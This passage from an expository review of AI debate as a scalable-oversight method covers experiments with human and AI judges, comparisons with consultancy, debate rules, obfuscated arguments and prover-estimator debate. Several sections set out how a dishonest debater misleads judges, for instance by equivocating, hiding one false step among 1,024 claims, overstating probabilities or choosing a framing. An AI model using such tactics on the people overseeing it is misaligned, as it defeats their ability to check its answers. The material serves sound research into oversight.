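Judges also assessed their own reliability better after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than always saying 50 per cent, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse. They were overconfident in both settings,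 especially when they claimed to be more than 80 per cent sure.

The study provides less evidence about whether debate can overcome prejudice than its design suggests. Sceptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general views about COVID-19 hardly put them at a disadvantage on these claims. A mask sceptic, for example, may readily accept that cloth masks work badly. To test whether debate can correct people's prejudices, an experimenter needs questions on which those prejudices favour the wrong answer.

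### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote questions of this kind for an experiment with 507 people, published in October 2026 as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten developments in science and technology that many people know little about, including controlled nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal.

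Participants then chose between two more specific statements. One said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other said that the United States funded research into such flights and gave up after deciding they were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will naturally prefer the second statement, which is false.

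Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The debater arguing for the true statement could point out that Concorde, a British-French supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy, so no one could learn from an earlier one.

Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after judging a debate alone, 38 were right before and 53 after, a rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one. Of the 80 who had a consultant, 41 were right before and 39 after, with 16 correcting a wrong answer and 18 giving up a right one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than the debate group's rise from 58 to 68.

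The debate group's low starting point makes its gain look more impressive than it is. The group was initially right 41.3 per cent of the time when choosing between two answers, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if the debate had only persuaded people to ignore their hunches and guess. They probably didn't guess, since they gave up only four of their 38 initially right answers and guessing would have lost them far more. Still, the final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance, because coin tosses would score at least that high in about one experiment in eleven.

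The consultancy group started at 51.3 per cent accuracy, so it had fewer errors to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. The groups ended about nine percentage points apart, but each had so few people that the true difference could plausibly be zero.

Adding two other groups from the same experiment gives a fairer estimate. Their members also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. The three groups together had 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 per cent, which is near chance, to 58.6 per cent. Fifty-eight of them corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the headline figure of sixteen but is based on many more people. The advantage over consultancy remains less certain, because only 80 people had a consultant.

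People with the wrong general belief gained most. In the original debate group, their accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, while the accuracy of people with the right belief rose from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and people with the wrong belief had more room to improve because they started lower.

### Whether the correction carries over to related questions

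A developer cannot hold a debate about everything, so it would help if one debate improved a person's answers to related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people. After the debate about American policy, for example, they asked whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight that showed such aircraft were not feasible. Participants were right 50.6 per cent of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the related question after it.

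Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because this final accuracy was almost the same as that of the people who answered the debated question. But this accuracy was not significantly better than chance. Both groups were small, and the gap between them could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the similar results are weak evidence that the groups were equally accurate.

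If the effect is real, it may also be narrower than it sounds. Carro and colleagues told the debaters to argue in line with the general statement behind their answer. A judge who learns from the debate that Concorde carried paying passengers already knows most of what they need to answer the question about the accident. This carry-over would be useful, but it comes from knowing one more fact and doesn't show that the judge has got better at weighing arguments.

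### Voting and discussion

Panels did better than individuals when their members voted separately. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of panels before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Under such a rule, one judge who is 95 per cent sure can outvote two who are each 40 per cent sure.

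The confidence-weighted vote produced the best result in the human experiments, but it beat a simple majority in this comparison by only two groups out of 72, and both methods started below chance. Accuracy depended heavily on the members' starting beliefs, as the mathematics of juries would suggest. With confidence weighting, groups reached the right answer 86.1 per cent of the time when most members had started with the right general belief, and 44.4 per cent of the time when most had started with the wrong one.

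Discussing the debate afterwards did not measurably improve people's accuracy. One group of 127 people joined small online chats lasting three to ten minutes, in which a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the chat and 62.2 per cent after it. Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change well within the range of chance. Average confidence rose by about five points in both groups, so a developer who took growing confidence as a sign that people were converging on the truth would have been misled.

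Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. People who had read a debate and reported confidence of at least 75 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all those who had read one. Increasing the threshold to 85 raised accuracy by only one more point and left just over a quarter of the verdicts. Khan and colleagues had much better results with their trained judges and hidden stories. When they kept only verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, they retained 65 per cent of the questions and accuracy was 94 per cent.

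### AI models in the judge's place

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use AI models instead. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

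The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could do little except persuade them of wrong ones. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to start from a wrong general belief. With this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. The models may have been following the instruction instead of weighing the arguments, so this is a poor imitation of a person who is sincerely mistaken.

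Discussion could make AI panels less accurate. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8 per cent) than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7 per cent). Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. But in panels of seven judges with different underlying models and personas, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent after discussion.

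Studies disagree on whether people or AI models judge debates more accurately. In Khan and colleagues' study, AI judges reached 76 per cent accuracy after debates, compared with 88 per cent for people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants reached 78.5 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for the participants themselves. Developers therefore cannot assume that a debate format that works for an AI judge will work for a person.

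### An adviser who is wrong half the time

All four of the experiments that compared debate with consultancy for human judges found a similar gap.

| Experiment | After one adviser | After debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% | 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60.0% | 70.1% | 10 points |
| Carro and colleagues | 48.8% | 57.6% | 9 points |

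In all of them, the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time. That makes consultancy easy to beat, because judges often believe a lone adviser whether or not the adviser is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems argued equally persuasively for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answers. False claims were less persuasive than true ones when people were already confident of the truth, but few people were. Participants gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong.

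Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much depends on the adviser. Their judges ended up right 84 per cent of the time when the consultant was right and 37 per cent when the consultant was wrong. If judges responded in the same way to a consultant who was right a fraction q of the time, their accuracy would be

$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q)$$

If the adviser is right half the time (q = 0.5), this gives an accuracy of about 60 per cent, as in the experiment. At q = 0.7 it gives 70 per cent, the same as debate, and at q = 0.9 it gives 79 per cent. Michael and colleagues' human consultants fooled judges 40 per cent of the time when they defended the wrong answer. By the same calculation, they would need to be right around 86 per cent of the time to match debate. Real judges would probably trust a better adviser more, which would lower both break-even points.

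There is still a good reason to make the consultant wrong half the time. Developers want a method that works when an AI system is mistaken or dishonest, and they may not know when that is. If the consultant is nearly always right, judges can score well by believing everything, and the experiment shows little about whether they would notice a lie. Consultancy with random answers tests whether judges can tell truth from falsehood, but not whether a debate is better than asking a good AI system and accepting its answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI model that could read the story answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly, more than the human judges did after a debate.

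Recchia and colleagues argue that experimenters should also compare debate with open consultancy, in which the AI system defends the answer it thinks is right. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any scalable-oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. Kenton and colleagues had tested open consultancy with AI judges, and the consultant was equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer. In open debate, where one debater chose its answer and another argued against it, the judges were much better at noticing wrong answers but slightly less likely to accept right ones.

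### People checking an AI system that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple ways of helping people check an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5. Those who only talked to it were right 69 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the AI system alone. Others also saw its arguments for both answers, which amounted to a one-turn debate, and were right 73 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the AI system. Seeing the second argument may have reduced the loss of accuracy, but it did not make people useful for checking the AI system's answers.

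In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. The group with the list was right 73 per cent of the time and the group without it 74 per cent. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting GPT-4's answers.

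The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI system. One participant who had chosen a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of the suggested points would have led a layperson towards the right answer.

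This result partly supports debate, since an opposing debater's job is to supply the reasoning for Option B. Recchia and colleagues did not test a multi-turn debate, and they say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. But their participants had seen the AI system's answer before they began checking it, as most people who use these systems do. The human experiments that favour debate did not tell judges which answer was the AI system's own. A judge who knows this, or thinks they do, may consider the opposing debater's arguments less carefully.

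Recchia and colleagues also found a different explanation for a result that Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported in 2022, in which people talking to an AI system answered hard questions better than either people or the AI system alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had suggested that careful questioning helped. But in the transcripts for general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered wrongly (5.6), and people did best when they sent none.

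A simple strategy could produce this pattern. Suppose someone knows the answers to 50 questions out of 100, and an AI system is right on 70 per cent of those questions and 70 per cent of the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the AI system on the others, they get 85 right and beat the AI system without checking anything it said. A team can therefore outperform both of its members without any real oversight. The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy, because longer conversations may just reflect harder questions. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for questions about long stories, where participants could rarely have known the answer beforehand.

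### Hearing both sides, or hearing them argue

Debate may help judges because they hear a second side, or because the two sides answer each other. Double consultancy, in which judges hear both sides but neither rebuts the other, helps to distinguish these explanations. Arnesen and colleagues used it with AI judges that could not read the stories under discussion.

| Method | Easier questions | Harder questions |
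|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants who do not reply to each other | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate had a nine-point advantage over a single consultant on both the easier and the harder questions. On the easier ones, almost all of that advantage came from hearing a second case. On the harder ones, nearly four of the nine points appeared only when the two sides could answer each other. These differences are small, and human judges might respond differently. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for the human judges in the COVID-19 or science experiments, so some or most of their ten-point gain may have come from hearing a second case.

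## Rules and strategies that make a debate informative

A judge can learn more from two debaters who answer each other than from two separate cases, but only if the rules make it hard to dodge a good reply. An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but still have to show the judge the error in few words while the opponent tries to prevent it. Researchers have mostly discovered which rules help by running debates, seeing how the dishonest debater won, and changing the rules.

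### Shrinking the dispute

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes an exchange from the image game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The photograph is of a puppy in front of some bricks. The honest debater draws a rectangle around an ear and truthfully describes it as long and floppy. The liar draws a rectangle around part of the same ear and calls it the pointy ear of a cat. The judge sees only the rectangles, so both descriptions are plausible.

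The honest debater marks a spot where a cat's head would have to be and says that it shows brick. The liar answers that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater marks another rectangle and replies that it would then contain the edge of the bricks, but it is all one colour, at which point the liar resigns.

The dispute began over a whole animal and ended over the colour of a small patch, which one pixel could settle. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per game, but the threat of revealing it matters more than the reveal itself. Irving and colleagues point out that if Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't reveal his pixel to refute her, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

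An honest debater can also show that two of the liar's claims are inconsistent. The judge could understand without seeing the photograph that an ear behind the bricks requires an edge somewhere. This helps when there is no pixel to reveal, because the judge only has to compare the two claims.

It is harder for a debater to help the judge by naming a bias that the opponent is exploiting. If a debater says that three of the opponent's five reasons for choosing Bali are the same reason in different words, a judge who counts reasons can check this. But a liar can just as easily say "my opponent is trying to impress you with jargon", so judges should give such accusations weight only when the debater points to something in the transcript.

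All these strategies depend on the judge treating one exposed flaw as decisive. Competitive debaters lose marks if they leave an argument unanswered, whereas in AI debate they need to refute only one of several. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will find this unnatural. A judge who hears one moving argument and one misleading argument may still believe the moving one after the other is refuted.

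The honest player usually won the image game, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player would only have to describe the picture, while the liar would have to invent a consistent one quickly. Most people would struggle to do this, but a trained AI system might not.

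### Evading the point

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried harder questions. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains that the team took short problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

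The main problem was evasion. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether an iceberg of varying density would still leave the water level unchanged. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, and the debaters repeated the most appealing parts of their cases.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters make an argument of two to four claims, then object to parts of each other's arguments. Each debater must concede or contest every objection. One contested objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, and the judge decides the debate on the last and narrowest dispute. To be cautious, the team let the liar choose which objection to pursue.

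Dishonest debaters found ways around this too. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano listed the tactics they had seen and a rule against each.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a precise answer | Rounds that narrow to one contested claim |
| Using true claims to give a false impression | An extra question, open to dispute, about which answer the claims support |
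| Changing the meaning of a term | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question for ever | A small charge for choosing what to discuss next |
| Overstating a probability | A score that punishes false confidence |

A liar could create a false impression by breaking a physics problem down in the wrong way and then saying only true things about the pieces, which left the honest debater no single claim to attack. Honest debaters also did worse when they spent the debate criticising the liar's approach instead of presenting their own, so the team required both sides to build a case.

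Debates need a scoring rule that penalises overstated probabilities, because the usual way of picking a winner rewards them. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. An honest debater reports 98 per cent, and a liar reports 99.99 per cent. A judge who favours whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome will favour the liar 98 times in 100. Under the logarithmic penalty that developers use to fit reward models, the honest debater loses about 9.8 points over a hundred such claims and the liar loses about 18.4, nearly all of it on the two claims that turn out false.

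### An iceberg in a full tub

Because the rounds make a liar defend a specific claim, changing what the claim means became a more important tactic. Suppose an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub filled to the brim with water, and the air escapes. The iceberg weighs almost exactly what it did before, so it pushes aside the same amount of water and nothing spills. The liar claims that the tub overflows because the iceberg sits lower without its air and its displacement goes up.

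If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is now under water. But the water does not spill, because air no longer takes up space below the waterline. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but displacement does not increase. The liar uses the first meaning when the honest debater disputes the increase and the second when the honest debater disputes the spill.

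The debaters did not have enough room to explain this trick, because each argument was limited to 250 characters, or about 40 words. The judge also could not simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too when they write only 40 words about physics.

The team's answer was cross-examination. The experimenters save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy does not know which part of the argument the opponent is challenging. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of both ice and air below the waterline or the volume of ice alone.

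- If the copy answers "only ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because more ice under water does not mean that more water has to move.
- If the copy answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.
- If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater rewords the question, and shows the judge the refusals if they continue.

The honest debater can ask the copy the question roughly ten times and quote any contradictory answers. This questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

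In theory, cross-examination allows debate to settle a class of problems called NEXP, in which the proof of an answer may be exponentially long. That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several physics debates, though those debates are weaker evidence than a trial in which people outside the team try to defeat cross-examination.

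Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested that a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answer on the debater's behalf. AI debaters can be copied, but a dishonest one benefits from being unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of itself while still giving the same answers as its own saved copies. Barnes and colleagues think this game may have no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge.

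### A judge who said nothing

Cross-examination makes debaters clarify what they mean, but it does not reveal what the judge has misunderstood. In the first of OpenAI's informal expert debates, the judge misread the question about PP and BPP, and the honest debater never found out. The experimenters had kept the judge almost silent because they planned to show the transcript to other people, so that nobody could identify the liar from a hesitation or a facial expression. The judge's silence also hid the confusion, and a misunderstanding that Irving and Askell call easy to correct decided the debate.

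In the second debate, on quantum computers and boolean satisfiability, the judge could interrupt. The liar claimed that Shor's algorithm, a real method for factoring numbers, also solves satisfiability quickly. The honest debater wanted to discuss a proof that limits the speed of any quantum method that uses only the circuit's inputs and outputs. The liar said an algorithm would be easier to argue about, and the judge chose the algorithm. The algorithm was confusing to debate, and the honest debater soon had to admit that they could not say exactly where the liar's method failed without a long calculation.

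When the discussion became too technical, the judge asked both sides to agree on a piece of evidence or a simple claim that would settle it. The honest debater then used their one permitted quotation for Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. In quantum mechanics, each outcome has a number called an amplitude, and its probability is the amplitude squared. The liar had said that each step of the algorithm subtracts an amount from one amplitude and adds the same amount to another.

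A judge can check this with ordinary arithmetic. Amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the first amplitude to the second makes both 0.7, and the probabilities then add up to 0.98. The liar replied that a measurement after each step corrects the total. The honest debater answered that the rule must also hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its 3,000-word limit.

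Every judge identified the liar this time, but the two debates were about different questions, so the judge's freedom to speak may not explain the difference. Khan and colleagues later found that asking questions did not help judges of debates about stories. Questions also have drawbacks, since they take time, bring back some of the clues that a written transcript hides, and reveal to the liar what the judge finds hard to follow. In the quantum debate, one of the judge's choices sent the discussion where the liar wanted it, and a later request brought it back.

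### Quotations, turns and length limits

The Wikipedia sentence was useful because the judge could trust it. Debate needs some evidence of this kind, since argument alone can't settle how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. Verified quotations stop a liar from inventing evidence, but not from choosing true sentences that mislead. Relying on them can also put an honest debater at a disadvantage when no quotable sentence states their point. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out an honest argument about icebergs, they found one step on which the honest side would probably lose, because the argument's author had not considered which Wikipedia quotations would be available.

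Taking turns gives debaters unequal chances, because the first speaker can set the terms of the discussion and the last speaker goes unanswered. In the 2018 digit experiment with four pixels, when the liar did not have to name a digit, the honest player won 68.4 per cent of games if it moved last and 51.0 per cent if the liar did. When the liar had to name a digit at the start, the figures were 86.7 and 83.8 per cent. Making the liar commit to a digit reduced the advantage of moving last from about 17 percentage points to 3, at least in a game where nobody could fake the evidence.

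Simultaneous turns remove the advantage completely, and the OpenAI team adopted them. But neither side can answer a statement until the next round, so each has to guess what the other is about to say, somewhat as in rock-paper-scissors. Irving and colleagues warn that this could make the game noisier and harder to learn.

Another option is to hold the debate twice, with the speaking order swapped the second time, and ask the judge who did better overall. This keeps the direct replies but doubles the reading. It would have shown how much speaking first mattered in Liu and colleagues' detective experiment. Irving and colleagues also mention giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go, but judges would then have to award scores instead of naming a winner.

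Length limits reduce how much the judge has to read and stop a debater from overwhelming the opponent with claims. They may also make manipulation harder. Irving and colleagues doubt that a very capable system could take control of a judge's thinking in one short sentence, and if it needs several, the opponent has a chance to point out what is happening. But a tight limit can leave a debater's wording unclear, as in the iceberg debate. The OpenAI team let debaters label a piece of text and refer back to it by number, which saves space but does not make an unclear phrase clearer.

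### One false step in 1,024

None of these rules helps an honest debater who cannot find the error in an opponent's argument. Barnes had this problem while arguing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes could also argue that they were unequal by using Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure. When arguing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say why.

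Barnes and Christiano then worked out how to construct such arguments on purpose. Suppose a liar has to defend a false claim, F. The liar picks a related statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, claim 1 is wrong. If A is true, claim 2 is wrong, because F is false. Exactly one claim is therefore wrong, but an honest debater who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which. The liar can split each claim in the same way, which gives four claims with one error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

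Suppose an argument depends on 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks ten claims at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the error, and would have to check 973 to have a 95 per cent chance. If the debate follows a single line of argument and the honest debater guesses at each split, it reaches the error on average once in 1,024 debates. Any one claim is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, which would satisfy most judges, even though the conclusion is certainly false.

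If the judge requires the honest debater to find the error or lose, obfuscated arguments will always win. But the judge also cannot reject every long argument that might contain an error, because an honest debater may need 1,024 steps that are all correct, and a liar can reply that one of them must be wrong without knowing which. A debate over an obfuscated argument and a debate over a correct long one look almost identical to the judge. In both, one side says the argument is very probably sound, the other says it probably contains an error, and whichever step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

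Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying. They did not systematically test whether other experts would find the errors, so the problem may be less general than they feared. But honest arguments were also long. Two that they mapped out had more than 20 steps before they were half finished. In one of them, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

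An expert can know an answer without being able to find the mistake in an argument against it. Experts often rely on concepts and experience that a layperson does not share, so an argument that a layperson can check may look nothing like the expert's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same gap for AI systems, whose reasoning may be short in a form they can check but impossibly long in a form people can check.

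Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find an error if there were one. The argument must therefore be fairly short, or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were wrong. They thought many important decisions had no argument of either kind.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first published in 2025, changes debate so that an honest Bob no longer has to find the error in Alice's argument. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

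1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward that is larger the more likely he thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
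4. The scoring rule compares Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one that his new probabilities imply. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses it. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

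Consider the liar's argument when it has four claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 75 per cent chance of being true. The main claim needs all four, so he gives it a probability of zero, and his numbers are consistent. Alice picks one of the four and says that 75 per cent is too low. If the judge finds the claim true, she gains 0.25, and if the judge finds it false, she loses 0.75. On average she gets

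$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.25-\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.75=0.$$

She also earns nothing on average by saying that 75 per cent is too high, because she hid the error so well that even she cannot exploit it.

Now suppose all four claims are true, Alice knows it, and Bob bluffs with the same probabilities. She says 75 per cent is too low and gains 0.25 every time. This gain more than makes up for the reward she missed at the start when Bob rejected her answer, because the stakes were lower then.

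The theorem has two parts. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable in a sense explained below, earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does. Here d is the number of times she breaks a claim down, and ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and who holds her average reward to

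$$\frac{P(\text{Alice is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. If Alice is right on only 80 per cent of questions, she gets at most about 80 per cent of what honesty would have guaranteed her. When Alice has to settle on a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply, she does best by answering nearly every question correctly. The guarantee is an average, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer in a particular debate.

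An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose that two thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion depends on all of 60 studies being right, ρ is 60, and a doubt of less than 2 per cent about each study could be enough to overturn it.

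Stability also affects how many debates training takes. Developers need on the order of ρ^d debates before they see a useful difference between honest and dishonest answers. Suppose Alice breaks claims down five times, into three subclaims each time. If every claim needs all three subclaims, ρ is 3 and ρ^d is 243, the same as for random search. If all three are true but any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5 and ρ^d is about 8.

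When an argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it by giving slightly low probabilities, even if the argument is correct. Alice then loses unless she can find a stable argument for the same answer. The protocol therefore rejects honest but delicate arguments along with obfuscated ones, so it does not solve the problem Barnes and Christiano posed, which was to tell the two apart. Rejecting both is reasonable if accepting a false conclusion is worse than missing a true one, but it may rule out long chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs. Debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs in those cases and debate only messier evidence.

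The original version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors. Even in the corrected proof, the bound on Bob's computation grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims but more than ten billion for ten, so Alice has to break her claims into very few subclaims.

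The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it. It shows that a good enough Bob exists but doesn't show that training would produce him. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he has a strong reply to her current strategy.

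## Questions of value with no known right answer

Researchers have worked out most of these rules on questions that physics can answer, such as whether a tub overflows. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell want to use debate for questions that science can't answer, such as whether an AI assistant should warn a hiker or simply help. But nearly all the evidence about debate comes from questions with known answers.

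Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a similar problem in AI safety research. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criterion for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, people's judgement is systematically wrong, which leaves room for judge hacking. Scientists often discover shared errors when later results contradict them, as happened with the aether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light. A mistaken verdict about what a hiker wants may never be contradicted, because the hiker might get used to the warnings rather than complain about them.

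### From facts to values

Anyone who cites experiments with known answers in support of debates about values is relying on four claims:

1. Debate makes judges more accurate on questions with known answers.
2. It does so because a false argument is easier to expose than to defend.
3. An argument that leads someone away from their considered preference also contains something an opponent can expose.
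4. People who judge debates about facts well also judge debates about values well.

If all four are true, debate should bring people's verdicts closer to what they would prefer on reflection.

The claim that debate makes judges more accurate has fair support, since human judges did about ten points better after a debate than after hearing one adviser who was wrong half the time. It is less certain why debate helped. Much of the benefit may have come from seeing genuine quotations from a text the judges couldn't read themselves, and a quotation can't establish how much a hiker minds being nagged.

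It is also unclear whether people who judge debates well in one subject will judge them well in another. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to transfer between subjects, but they think the ability to evaluate an argument might. An experimenter can check whether the best judges of debates about law are also the best judges of debates about physics. The same check is impossible for debates about values, though Irving and Askell suggest comparing judges' verdicts with those of people who had longer to think.

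The case for debate is weakest where it assumes that an opponent will have something to expose. Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation. One debater says that 90 patients in 100 survive it, and the other says that 10 in 100 die. Both are telling the truth, so neither has a lie to refute. Either can point out that the figures are equivalent, but the patient may still feel differently about the operation depending on which one they heard first. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the general point that an overseer can verify the right proposition and still come away with an interpretation that a debater chose. The judge could ignore the framing if the question were how many patients survive, but how the odds strike this patient is part of the answer to whether they want the operation.

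Irving and Askell expect a comparison between two forms of debate to generalise to questions of value more reliably than an accuracy figure. If simultaneous speeches reduce the effect of speaking order in debates about icebergs, they may well do so in debates about holidays, even if nobody can say how often the verdicts about holidays are right.

### Debates about moral dilemmas

Few researchers have run debates on questions without a right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did so in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* to find out whether AI debaters argue better for the side they already favour. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it.

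To measure their leanings, four AI models were each asked every question five times and required to take a clear position in at most 50 words. Each model's most common answer counted as its leaning. The questions were then reworded, and any on which a model changed its answer were dropped. This left 145 questions, fewer than half of the original set, and probably removed many of the hardest. The remaining questions included whether a judge should accept a bribe and whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications.

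In the simultaneous format, each debater wrote three speeches of about 200 words. Every pair of models debated every question twice, switching sides the second time. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged each debate with the speeches in both orders. Carro and colleagues converted the wins into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. These ratings rest on the same kind of formula as a reward model's scores, and a debater with a 50-point lead should win about 57 per cent of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for the side they favoured.

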